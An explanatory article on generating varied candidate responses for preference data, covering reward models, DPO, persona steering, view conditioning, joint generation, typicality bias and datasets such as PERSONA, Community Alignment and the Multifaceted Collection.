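# Using Personas and Viewpoints to Generate Varied Responses for Preference Data

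## What preference data is and why the responses must differ

Preference data records which of several responses to the same prompt someone prefers. A prompt is the text a user gives a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to write a response. Developers train models on these choices to produce more of what people like, and they use further choices to test the result. The choices can also show how people differ, since two readers may prefer different responses from the same pair. This only happens if the responses differ in ways that matter to readers, and language models tend to produce similar responses. Some developers therefore vary the responses on purpose. In persona steering, they describe a person to the model and ask for a response written as or for that person. In view conditioning, they give the model an opinion or an approach and ask for a response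 that follows it.

### From a prompt to a trained model

Developers usually start by training a model on examples of good answers. They then generate two or more responses from it for each prompt, and a labeller chooses the one they prefer. A choice between two responses produces a preference pair, which consists of the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response. Depending on the interface, labellers either pick a response or use a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers commonly reduce the scale to a two-way label before training.

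A preference label means only that the labeller judged one response better than the other. As Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the preferred response is often not a correct answer, and both candidates may be right or both wrong. Labellers find comparing responses much easier than writing a good one themselves, which is a large part of the method's appeal. The labeller can also be another language model. Lambert reports that academic studies find such labels perform about as well as human ones, while the leading companies still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

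Developers next turn the pairs into a training signal, and the common way is to fit a reward model. This is usually a language model with an added output layer that gives one number, the reward, for a prompt and response together. The formula that connects rewards to choices comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. For two responses A and B with rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the chance that a labeller prefers A is

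$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88% and a gap of 3 about 95%. Only the gap matters. Adding ten to both rewards changes nothing, so a reward has no meaning except beside another reward for the same prompt.

To fit the reward model, developers minimise the average of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all pairs. The loss is 0.69 for a pair whose responses get equal rewards, 0.31 if the preferred response's reward is higher by 1, and 1.31 if it is lower by 1. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards responses with higher rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

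Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from a known result about the reinforcement learning step. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty, the best possible model $\pi$ takes the starting probability of each response $y$ to a prompt $x$, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that relation for the reward gives

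$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on the prompt}$$

The last term is very hard to compute, but it is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference between their rewards. Developers can therefore replace the rewards in the loss with the language model's own probabilities and train on the pairs directly. Each update makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, with extra weight on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. DPO is simpler to run than the older method, but it still learns from the difference between two texts.

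### One prompt and two groups of readers

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." One group of users prefers a reply that draws on religious faith, while another prefers a secular reply, for instance that healing takes time.

In the first case, both candidates are secular and equally good. One says that healing takes time, the other that grief has no schedule. The reward gap is zero for every reader, so each group chooses each reply half the time, and a million labels would show the same split. The religious readers may have wanted something else entirely, but the data would not show it. Zhang and colleagues compare this to offering an apple or a banana to someone who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit. If one reply were better written, both groups would lean towards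 it, and the model would learn something about writing but still nothing about religion.

Now suppose the candidates differ, with A secular and B religious. A's reward is 1 higher than B's for secular readers and 1 lower for religious readers.

| Candidates | Secular readers who choose A | Religious readers who choose A | Both groups pooled in equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both secular, equally good | 50% | 50% | 50% |
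| A secular, B religious | 73% | 27% | 50% |

The two groups prefer different replies, but the last column is the same in both rows. A reward model fitted to the pooled labels would therefore give the two replies equal rewards, as if no reader had a preference. Unequal group sizes do not solve the problem. If secular readers make up 80% of the labellers, the pooled share for A is 64%, and the fitted gap is 0.57 in favour of the secular reply, which is too small for secular readers and has the wrong sign for religious ones.

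Pooling also loses most of the information about how strongly people feel. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that standard training on pooled choices ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. Suppose the 80% who are secular prefer A by a gap of 1, as before, and the 20% who are religious prefer B by a gap of 6. The average reward now favours the religious reply. The pooled choices still favour the secular one, by 59% to 41%, because religious readers choose B almost every time but each choice counts the same however strongly they feel. *Distributional Preference Learning* also gives a hypothetical example in which a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly well-off customers, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid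 programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which benefits the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who need the money. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) extends the Borda result to DPO, and adds that no method can recover the average reward from anonymous choices.

So the data must also record who chose. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that an anonymous 50/50 split fits at least three situations equally well: everyone is choosing at random, two groups hold firm and opposite preferences, or nobody has a preference and the interface forces a choice. No test on anonymous two-way labels can tell these apart. Asking the same people twice can reveal the firm split. In the grief example, two labellers picked at random disagree 50% of the time, while one labeller who sees the same pair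 twice gives different answers only 39% of the time (2 × 0.73 × 0.27, assuming the two answers are independent given the person's group). Under pure chance, both figures would be 50%. Separating chance from indifference takes a further option, such as a "no preference" button. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also suggests a third answer as one remedy when groups with different preferences share a dataset.

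The proof assumes an idealised labeller whose type stays fixed, and the experiments behind it use synthetic data. Real people get tired or remember their first answer. The practical advice still holds, and it is easy to follow. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025), a method for fitting a model to individual users, adds an identifier for the labeller to each preference pair, so that several choices by one person describe that person's taste. The identifier doesn't help with the first row of the table, though. If both candidates are secular, the choices between them are effectively random, even when we know who made each one.

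### How to ask for a different reply

Developers could wait for a religious reply to turn up by chance, or they could ask for one. Singh and colleagues use both persona steering and view conditioning to do so. For the grief prompt, an instruction for persona steering might read:

> Reply to the message "I'm struggling with a loss." Write for this person: a 70-year-old widow and retired nurse who prays every day and sings in her church choir.

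A second instruction would describe someone else, perhaps a 35-year-old engineer with no religion, and the two replies would become the candidates. Because the first instruction does not tell the model to write about faith, the model has to infer from the description what kind of comfort would suit the woman, and it may go by her age or nursing career instead of her faith.

View conditioning takes two steps. The developer first asks for the different approaches that a reply could take, and the model might list comfort from faith, patience with one's own grief, and practical help such as a bereavement counsellor. A separate instruction then goes out for each approach:

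> Reply to the message "I'm struggling with a loss." Keep to this approach: comfort can come from faith and prayer.

This leaves less to infer, because the instruction names the point on which the replies should differ. The instruction also doesn't describe a person, so it doesn't indicate who would welcome the reply.

### Author, reader and judge

The word "persona" has several uses, which are easy to confuse because the same description can serve in all of them. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, distinguishes role-playing, where the model writes as the persona, from personalisation, where the persona describes the user the model is writing for. The survey also covers models that play a role to evaluate text. In preference data, a persona can therefore describe the author of a response, its intended reader, or the judge of a pair of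 responses.

The same widow can be the author, the intended reader or the judge. When she is the author, the model writes what she would say to a grieving friend, perhaps about the prayers that helped her after her husband's funeral. When she is the intended reader, the model writes to her as an assistant and might ask whether her church runs a bereavement group. When she is the judge, the model receives two finished replies and picks the one she would prefer.

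What a person would write is a poor guide to which response they would choose. A devout woman may write a religious letter of condolence and still want a chatbot to stick to practical advice. A developer who assumes that a persona would choose the response it wrote needs separate evidence that people choose this way. Making the persona the intended reader comes closer to what a preference label is supposed to capture, but the response still shows only the model's prediction of what that reader would like.

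Many projects use personas in more than one role. In *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 answer each prompt without a profile, then rewrite its answer to reflect a particular user's values, which makes the user the intended reader. They expected several answers drawn from one model to be too uniform, so they used this method instead. The same model, playing the user, also served as judge. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which also deals with the judge's role, starts from the problem that a model given a user's profile predicts some people's choices better than others', so its labels are less accurate for some people than for others.

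### What kind of variety, and how much

Two replies can differ without giving a reader any reason to prefer one. "Healing takes time" and "Give yourself time to heal" show surface diversity, which is variation in wording, length or style. A reply about prayer and a reply about counselling show substantive diversity, which is variation in opinions, reasons, values or advice. Increasing surface diversity does not guarantee more substantive diversity. Zhang and colleagues found that making models pick each word more randomly did not consistently widen the range of values in their replies. Researchers have tried several ways to measure substantive diversity, which takes more care than counting different words.

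Coverage is how much of the range of human responses a generated set includes, regardless of how common each response is. Representativeness is how closely the frequencies in the set match those in a real population. A set of four replies to the grief prompt that includes one religious reply covers the religious option, but it is not representative if half the population would give a religious reply.

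When real people choose between responses, it matters more that the responses cover the range of views than that they match how common each view is. A labeller can pick a religious reply only if one is offered, and the choices then show how many people want it. Representativeness matters more when a model acts as judge, using personas in place of people. Castricato and colleagues therefore built their 1,586 personas from US census records, so that the group would resemble the American population demographically. But even if personas match the population in age and occupation, the responses a model generates from them may still follow quite different proportions from those of real people.

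## Why separately sampled responses are too alike

Developers usually collect candidate responses by sending the same prompt to one or more models several times and sampling each response independently. As Song points out in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), models are trained only on the responses that were sampled, so any view missing from those responses is left out of training. To measure how much is missing, Zhang and colleagues asked people which responses they preferred, gave the same prompts to 21 language models, and compared the results.

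### What people preferred and what models wrote

The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each sample matched its country's population on age, gender, education and region. The researchers prepared 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for productivity tips, a wedding toast and help with talking to one's mother. Each participant saw 20 of the prompts and chose among four responses to each. Two responses took opposite positions on a question of values, and a third fell between them. The researchers generated these three with a model and picked them by hand. The fourth was the ordinary answer of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta.

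For 70% of the prompts, the positions came from two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of beliefs. One dimension runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress personal autonomy and tolerance of difference. In a pilot study with about 200 people per country, people's preferences differed notably along these two dimensions.

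A participant scored 1 for each secular-rational choice, 0.5 for each balanced one and 0 for each traditional one, and the average gave their position on that dimension. The same scoring applied to self-expression and survival choices. The five countries had similar results. In each, scores centred on the middle, but a substantial share of participants fell clearly into each of the four corners.

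The models then answered the same prompts freely, 20 times each. A simulated GPT-4o-based judge compared each answer with the balanced response that participants had seen, and scored it 1, 0.5 or 0. The judge agreed with the researchers' own labels 80% to 91% of the time. In English, nearly every model's score fell in the corner that combines secular-rational and self-expression values.

Zhang and colleagues report that these English responses matched only 41% of human preference scores. They took the lowest score that any model received on each dimension, then counted the people who scored at least that high on both. If the lowest model scores were 0.5 and 0.6, for example, a person who scored 0.7 and 0.8 would count as matched, but a person who scored 0.7 and 0.4 would not. The other 59% of people scored below every model on at least one dimension. This method overstates the match, since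 it also counts people whose scores are far above every model's. The figure also compares averages over many prompts, so it does not mean that models give people the response they want 41% of the time.

The figure also depends on which choices the analysis includes. Participants picked Llama's ordinary answer 61% of the time in the United States, about half the time in Italy and France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. The main analysis leaves these choices out because the ordinary answer usually leaned the same way as the other models, which gave that side two of the four options. But this discards most of the American participants' choices. Including them shifts people's scores towards self-expression, so the 41% would probably rise. Even then, every country has many people on the survival side, and the split between traditional and secular-rational preferences stays balanced.

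The slant was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi. But most preference datasets are almost entirely in English.

### Why a higher temperature did not help

The obvious remedy is to make the model more random by raising its temperature. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. A temperature of $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. If one token has a probability of 96% and the only alternative has 4%, a temperature of 1 leaves both unchanged, while 0.5 lowers the alternative's probability to 0.2% and 2 raises it to 17%.

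Raising the temperature adds randomness to the choice of words, but most word choices have little to do with values. At a temperature of 1, GPT-4o gave four replies to the test prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" All four began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. The wording varied a little, but every reply took the same attitude to putting off work. To express a different attitude, the model would have to choose unlikely words at the few points that set the reply's direction. A higher temperature makes this more likely, but it also makes all the other words less reliable.

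Zhang and colleagues tried temperatures between 0 and 1 and found that coverage of the values did not rise steadily with temperature. *Is the Judge Its Twin* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Peeperkorn and colleagues, in which higher temperature was only weakly related to novelty and more strongly related to incoherence.

### How many draws it would take

Labellers usually see at most four candidates. With independent sampling at a temperature of 1, a set of four contained at least one traditional response 15% of the time and at least one survival response 30% of the time, averaged across models. If a view appears in a share $p$ of single responses, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent draws is

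$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

A view that appears in 4% of draws turns up in about 15% of sets of four, since 1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 0.15. A developer would need 23 draws to have more than a 60% chance of seeing it at least once. A view that turns up in 30% of sets of four appears in about 8.5% of draws, and a developer would need nine draws to have more than a 53% chance of seeing it.

These calculations assume the same rate for every prompt, which is unlikely. Suppose instead that 15% of prompts always produce a traditional response and the rest never do. Coverage in sets of four is again 15%, but extra draws would not raise it. Any variation in the rate between prompts or models makes extra draws less useful, so 23 draws is the best case.

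### Asking for all the candidates at once

Generating responses jointly gives more variety without extra samples. Zhang and colleagues told a model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" and explained how to mark where each response starts. The model writes its second response with the first in its context, so a secular first response makes another secular one less likely. They call this negatively correlated sampling.

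With this instruction, coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60% and coverage of survival values from 30% to 53%, although the instruction does not mention religion, security or any other value. Coverage of the other two values did not fall. For the procrastination prompt, one GPT-4o reply now offered a chat as a needed break, another suggested talking through the task, a third asked whether the user had tried working for just five minutes, and the last said that life isn't all about productivity. A reader who values hard work and one who values leisure would probably choose different replies from this set.

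Even with this method, four in ten sets had no traditional response, and nearly half had no survival response. Some models also follow the instruction only loosely. For example, all four of Qwen2.5-72B's replies to the procrastination prompt approved of taking a break. The developer can't choose which values appear, whereas Castricato and colleagues, who also avoided ordinary sampling, used user profiles to choose them. Singh and colleagues compared temperature sampling with view conditioning.

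### Does the variety help training?

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether models learn more from the more varied candidates. They took about 6,000 prompts from PRISM, an earlier preference dataset of conversations about values, and prepared three versions of the data. In the first, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct generated the candidates independently. The second kept PRISM's original candidates, from 21 different models. In the third, the same Llama model generated the candidates jointly. The GPT-4o judge then acted as a labeller with a single fixed preference, such as for traditional values, and picked the candidate in each set that best fitted it.

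They tried four ways of teaching this taste to two Llama models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. The simplest used no training and gave the model ten prompts with their preferred responses as in-context examples. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to reproduce the preferred responses. DPO paired each preferred response with the three rejected ones. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, the model wrote four new responses to a prompt, and the judge compared each with a candidate from the dataset. Training then made the better responses in the group more likely.

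The judge then compared the adapted model's responses with the original model's on prompts held back from training. A win rate of 50% means that the method made no difference. The results for DPO with the smaller model are typical:

| Value to be learned | One model, independent | 21 models, independent | One model, joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
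| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Across the three fine-tuning methods, win rates rose from near chance with independently generated candidates to about 70–90% with jointly generated ones. The full range for joint generation was 55% to 96%, with the weakest results for secular-rational values. Using 21 models instead of one helped much less than joint generation, because the models share the same slant. Joint generation gave the highest win rate in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model. The exception was the smaller model with in-context examples of survival values, where no version of the data reached 50%.

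The evidence against independent sampling is stronger than the evidence for joint generation. The same judge labelled the data and graded the results, and its labels matched the researchers' own only 86% of the time on one dimension and 78% on the other. This hardly affects the negative result, because the models had to learn to match the judge's labels, right or wrong, and mostly could not do so from independent candidates. The positive result is less secure, because a model might score well by using cues that a person would care little about. For instance, one model fine-tuned towards secular-rational values began its answer to a question about organic food with "From a scientific perspective". Zhang and colleagues call the positive result comparatively weak because they tested only two dimensions of value.

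The GRPO runs also differed in the strength of the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. The researchers strengthened it because some models trained on the 21-model candidates collapsed into answering "no" to almost everything. Many runs on independent candidates had a stronger penalty than the matching runs on joint ones, and that alone would hold the independent runs' win rates near 50%. But the gap remains where the penalties were equal. For traditional values and the smaller model, the win rate was 51% with independent candidates from one model and 83% with joint ones.

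### The Community Alignment dataset

After these tests, Zhang and colleagues used joint generation to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. In the first turn of each conversation, labellers chose among three jointly generated responses and one ordinary one. In later turns, all four were jointly generated. The researchers also added instructions for the model to make each response self-contained and avoid openings that announce a perspective.

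About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The dataset links each person's choices, with a median of 67 comparisons per person against 19 in PRISM. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on the same responses. For 44% of comparisons, the labeller wrote a reason.

The labellers are not representative of their countries. They needed some English to follow the instructions, 69% of those in India were men, and the researchers could not balance the sample on education. However, the researchers do provide a subset of 2,215 people balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. The candidate responses all came from one Llama model, so the labellers could choose only among the values that this model expressed when asked for diversity.

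### Typicality bias

Why do models settle on such similar responses in the first place? Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), a separate team, trace part of the problem to preference data itself in *Verbalized Sampling*. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and easy to process. If labellers do too, they will favour typical text even when a less typical response is equally good. The paper calls this typicality bias and models the reward for a response as

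$$r = u + \alpha \log q$$

plus a noise term. Here $u$ is how useful the response really is, and $q$ is its probability under a base model, one that has learned from text but has had no training on instructions or preferences. The weight α measures how much people favour typical text, and would be zero if they cared only about usefulness.

The estimate of α comes from 6,874 pairs of responses in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for both correctness and overall helpfulness. The two responses in each pair had the same correctness rating, but the more probable one still tended to be rated more helpful, with α at 0.57 under one base model and 0.65 under another. This is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but weaker evidence that they are wrong to, because probable text may also be clearer, and clarity is part of being helpful.

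Even a small bias can have a large effect after training. As with DPO, the best possible model multiplies each starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. If the base model is the starting point and the reward is biased, the trained model's probability for a response is proportional to

$$q^{1 + \alpha/\beta} \, e^{u/\beta}$$

If two responses are equally useful, only the first factor differs between them, and its exponent is greater than one. Suppose a base model gives a secular reply 80% of the time and an equally good religious one 20% of the time, and α equals β, so the exponent is 2. The religious reply's share falls to 0.04 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 6%. The chance that four independent draws include it falls from 59% to about 22%. Using a model as the labeller may not remove the bias, since *Is the Judge Its Twin* cites a finding by Wataoka and colleagues that model judges also favour text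 they can easily predict.

Typicality bias cannot be the whole explanation. Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured the diversity of poems from Tulu 3, an open model, at successive stages of its training, using a separate model to score how far apart the poems were in meaning. The score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO, so most of the drop came before any training on preferences. Other models follow a different pattern. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After DPO, between 40% and 79% of the questions in one test got answers that all had the same meaning.

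### Verbalized Sampling

Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose a remedy called Verbalized Sampling, which needs no retraining. A model asked for a joke about coffee tends to give the most typical one. With Verbalized Sampling, the user instead asks for several jokes in one response, each with its probability. The most typical answer to that request is a varied set of jokes, whose distribution may be closer to the one the base model learned. The user can also ask only for responses with a probability below a threshold, such as 10%, and lower thresholds gave more variety.

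On poems, stories and jokes, Verbalized Sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of asking for one response at a time. With Tulu 3 after DPO, it kept diversity at about 30%, compared with 10.8% for ordinary prompting. When asked for stories beginning "Without a goodbye", one model wrote three times about a woman named Elara who had left her partner. With Verbalized Sampling, its stories were about an email from an old friend, the last star going out, and a DJ collapsing in the middle of a dance.

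The added benefit of the probabilities is less clear. Human raters scored the variety of jokes at 1.83 out of 4 for ordinary prompting, 2.93 for a plain list and 3.01 for Verbalized Sampling, so nearly all of the gain came from asking for several jokes together. For poems and stories, the plain list helped little and Verbalized Sampling helped more. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as a plain list, or worse. When GPT-4o gave as many as 100 answers to simple questions, a plain list request reached 93% coverage and the original Verbalized Sampling prompt reached 78%. Most of that gap came from the instruction's position in the prompt, since a plain list request placed where the Verbalized Sampling instruction had been reached 76%.

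Both tests concern creative writing or factual lists. The Community Alignment results are more directly relevant to preference data because they measure the values that responses express.

### When models vary too much

A model's answers can be too varied as well as too alike. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compares a model's variety with that of people answering the same question. It measures variety by collision probability, the chance that two independent answers are the same. If people split 50–50 between two answers, the collision probability is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. If a model splits 90–10, it is 0.82. Dividing the model's figure by the human one gives a ratio of 1.64. A ratio above 1 means the model is too uniform, and a ratio below 1 means it is too diverse, which the paper calls over-dispersion.

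The team tested four small models trained to follow instructions on three large opinion surveys. The prompt described a demographic group and asked for that group's answer. Three of the models were too uniform on every survey, with median ratios from 1.6 to 2.9, while the fourth model's ratio was close to 1. On programming problems, the team measured how similar two programs were in structure. Compared with human programmers, both Gemma models were too uniform and both Qwen models were too diverse.

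Supervised fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios towards 1, whether they started above or below it. On the surveys, all four models came within 10% of the human level after roughly 3,000 examples. Training on fewer examples could make the ratio worse. On one survey, the ratio for the model that had started close to 1 rose to 2.22 before it recovered. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that as a model's whole distribution of answers approaches the human distribution, its collision probability must approach the human one.

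These results are consistent with the account of typicality bias, because the fine-tuning here used answers sampled from people, whereas typicality bias comes from training on which answers people prefer. More preference data would not remove that bias. But the results do mean that a developer should not assume that a model is too uniform or that more variety is always better. A model with the right amount of variety can also still have the wrong opinions. If 90% of people say yes to a question and a model says no 90% of the time, the ratio is exactly 1.

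## Steering by persona

Unlike joint generation, persona steering gives developers some control over which values appear among the candidates, because they choose whom to describe. They must still decide what each description contains and how the model should use it. *PERSONA*, a dataset by Castricato and colleagues, is a useful first example because the researchers built both the personas and the preference pairs, and published the prompts they used to generate the responses.

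### Building the profiles

To make their personas resemble the US population, Castricato and colleagues needed to know which characteristics occur together. Ordinary census tables mostly give separate totals for each characteristic, such as age or veteran status. The researchers therefore used microdata from the American Community Survey, a US Census Bureau survey that releases the records of individual respondents. They built each profile in four stages:

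1. They sampled a set of basic attributes, such as age, occupation and income, from the microdata.
2. GPT-4 checked the result for contradictions, such as a child who earns hundreds of thousands of dollars. It rejected about 8.5% of the profiles, and the researchers drew new ones.
3. They added scores for the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), using published probabilities. They took core values, quirks and mannerisms from a list they had put together by hand.
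4. GPT-4 filled in the open-ended details, such as the person's lifestyle.

A complete profile has up to 33 attributes. One profile describes a 73-year-old retired manager, born in the Philippines, who supports the Democrats, loves gardening and scores low on agreeableness. Another describes a ten-year-old girl who hums while she concentrates and is "Too young to have political views".

Because GPT-4 can only judge whether a combination of traits seems plausible, the second stage may have removed some incongruous personas along with the errors. Such personas have traits that are unusual together but do occur in real people.

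### From a profile to a pair of responses

The prompts came from PRISM, which Zhang and colleagues also used. Castricato and colleagues started with 8,011 prompts and removed any that had no question mark or fewer than five words. GPT-4 then removed those that seemed unlikely to divide opinion. This left 3,868 prompts, and the researchers set aside 868 of them for testing.

They paired prompts with personas at random. In PRISM, people chose what to talk about, so the topic of a conversation carries information about the person. If most of the people who asked about abortion were religious, a model trained on their choices could learn to give religious answers to every question about abortion, whoever was asking. Random pairing removes this shortcut, so the model has to use the profile to predict what a persona wants. The drawback is that some pairings are unnatural. The ten-year-old, for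 example, could be paired with a question about immigration policy.

The researchers treated GPT-4's default response, written without the profile, as one for a "representative" user. GPT-4 then criticised this response from the persona's point of view and revised it to address the criticism. The researchers told GPT-4 to make the revision subtle and not to mention the persona's attributes. Without that instruction, the retired manager's replies might all mention her garden.

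For every persona, the instructions also told GPT-4 that the person prefers short answers and that the revision must be shorter than the original. This stops the rewrites from winning merely because they are longer. But the dataset assumes that a persona always prefers its own rewrite, so a model could predict many of the labels by picking the shorter response, without learning anything about the personas.

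Each of the 1,586 personas received 200 prompts, with one pair of responses per prompt. That makes 317,200 pairs, half of them for training. On average, about 79 personas share each of the 3,000 training prompts, so the dataset contains many rewrites for the same question. But each pair contains one rewrite and one default response, never two personas' rewrites. For the grief prompt, the religious widow's pair would probably offer a choice between a religious and a secular reply. The secular engineer's pair might contain two secular replies, since the default response would already suit him fairly well. A developer who wanted a sharper contrast could pair the widow's rewrite with the engineer's.

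Castricato and colleagues also tested how well models could write for a persona from scratch, with a simulated judge deciding whether each response suited the persona or needed revision. Only about 5% of responses passed when the model had not seen the profile. All the models did best when they first summarised the parts of the profile relevant to the question and then answered it. The summaries most often left out age and lifestyle. Many of the details in a 33-attribute profile may therefore have little effect on a given response, even though they make the profiles look very different.

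### Comparing GPT-4 with people

To check whether GPT-4 could play these roles, Castricato and colleagues recruited 80 people online to play the same roles. They assigned four participants to each of 20 personas. For each of ten questions, participants chose the response that their persona would prefer. The researchers compared the majority choice of three of the four participants with the model's choice.

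They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance. If $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. When two labellers each choose A half the time, they agree on 50% of pairs by chance. If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.7.

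GPT-4's kappa with the participants was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. If chance agreement was about 50%, GPT-4 made the same choice as the participants 80% to 90% of the time. These figures are rough because, with only ten questions per persona, one different answer changes kappa by about 0.2. The paper is inconsistent about how well GPT-4 did. It describes GPT-4's agreement as high, but reports that Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large agreed with people more, and one caption describes GPT-4's accuracy as relatively low.

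A larger problem is that participants were told to answer as the persona would and to ignore their own preferences. A 25-year-old student playing the retired manager has to guess what an older Filipino American woman would like, and may rely on the same stereotypes as GPT-4. High agreement therefore shows that the model and the participants interpret a description in similar ways. To find out whether either is right, researchers would have to recruit people who match the profiles and ask for their own preferences.

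Castricato and colleagues also used kappa to look for attributes that dominate a persona. For each attribute, they built 40 short personas from three other attributes, then added the attribute and measured how much the choices changed. No single attribute dominated. But these personas had only three or four attributes, so the test does not show how a model weighs 33.

### Stating values in a system message

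A developer can also describe what they want from a response without describing a person. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, put such descriptions in the system message, the text a developer places before a user's prompt to set how the model should behave. They suspected that open models followed unusual system messages poorly because their training had mostly used generic ones, such as "You are a helpful assistant". They built the Multifaceted Collection, a training set with almost 197,000 different system messages, to address this.

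The researchers began with four broad dimensions: style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. They divided these into 18 narrower ones and wrote 107 descriptions of specific values by hand. GPT-4 Turbo used these as examples to write new values suited to each of about 66,000 prompts from existing preference datasets. It produced three sets of values for each prompt, turned each set into a system message, and wrote a response to match. In one case, a user asks for a Python function that compares the lengths of two strings. The system message describes a programming mentor whose audience knows the basics, and includes instructions to give working code straight away, show several ways to solve the problem, and consider ethics.

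To build the preference pairs, Lee and colleagues chose one of the three system messages for each prompt. They used the response to that message as the preferred response and a response to one of the other two messages as the rejected one. The rejected response may therefore be just as good for a user with different values. The contrast is more direct than in PERSONA's pairs, where the rejected response is always the default. But three of the four dimensions concern presentation or how much the reader knows and wants to know, so the collection is better suited to teaching a model about formats and levels of expertise than about conflicts of opinion.

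Lee and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on the collection and called the result Janus. They tested it on 921 combinations of a prompt and a new system message. Human raters judged Janus's response to be at least as good as the other model's in 75.2% of comparisons with Mistral's own instruction-trained version, 72.4% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 66.4% with GPT-4. The raters followed scoring guides that a model had helped to write. Janus also did better than Mistral's version on three general tests of helpfulness that did not use these system messages.

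To find out which part of the data mattered, the researchers trained four versions of the model. GPT-4 Turbo scored each on the tailored prompts and on MT-Bench, a general test of conversation:

| Responses used in training | System message used in training | Tailored prompts (out of 5) | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generally helpful | None | 3.88 | 7.41 |
| Generally helpful | Default | 3.87 | 7.53 |
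| Varied | None | 4.01 | 7.61 |
| Varied | Varied | 4.17 | 7.74 |

Varied responses helped on their own, and about twice as much when the model was also given the values behind each one. The absolute scores call for some caution because GPT-4 Turbo also wrote the training data, but this equally affects the two versions trained on its varied responses.

These four versions learned by imitating responses. The preference pairs brought a smaller gain. A version trained on a third of the data scored 4.14, and DPO raised its score to 4.24. Without DPO, the same version scored 4.28 when a reward model trained on the pairs picked the best of 64 responses.

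### Personas made for one scenario

A fixed set of personas may not be relevant to a particular question. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) describes EthosAgents, a method that instead generates new personas for each question. A model reads a scenario, such as someone refusing a COVID-19 vaccine for political reasons, and generates six personas who might see it differently. Each has a name, a core value, an ethical framework, a right or duty, an emotion and a stakeholder role. For example, the "Public Health Steward" represents public health systems, values collective wellbeing and reasons as a utilitarian, judging actions by their total benefit and harm.

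A second model then writes a comment as each persona, and the main model combines the six comments into one answer. Zhong and colleagues measured what share of the values relevant to each scenario appeared in the answer. With Qwen2.5-7B as the main model, this value coverage rose from 32% to 44%. Coverage improved for five of the seven main models, but fell from 39% to 30% for Gemma-7B and from 27% to 21% for ChatGPT. The result for Qwen2.5-14B is unclear. Its coverage is 43% in the main results, up from 31% without personas, but only 26% in a later comparison that appears to use the same method.

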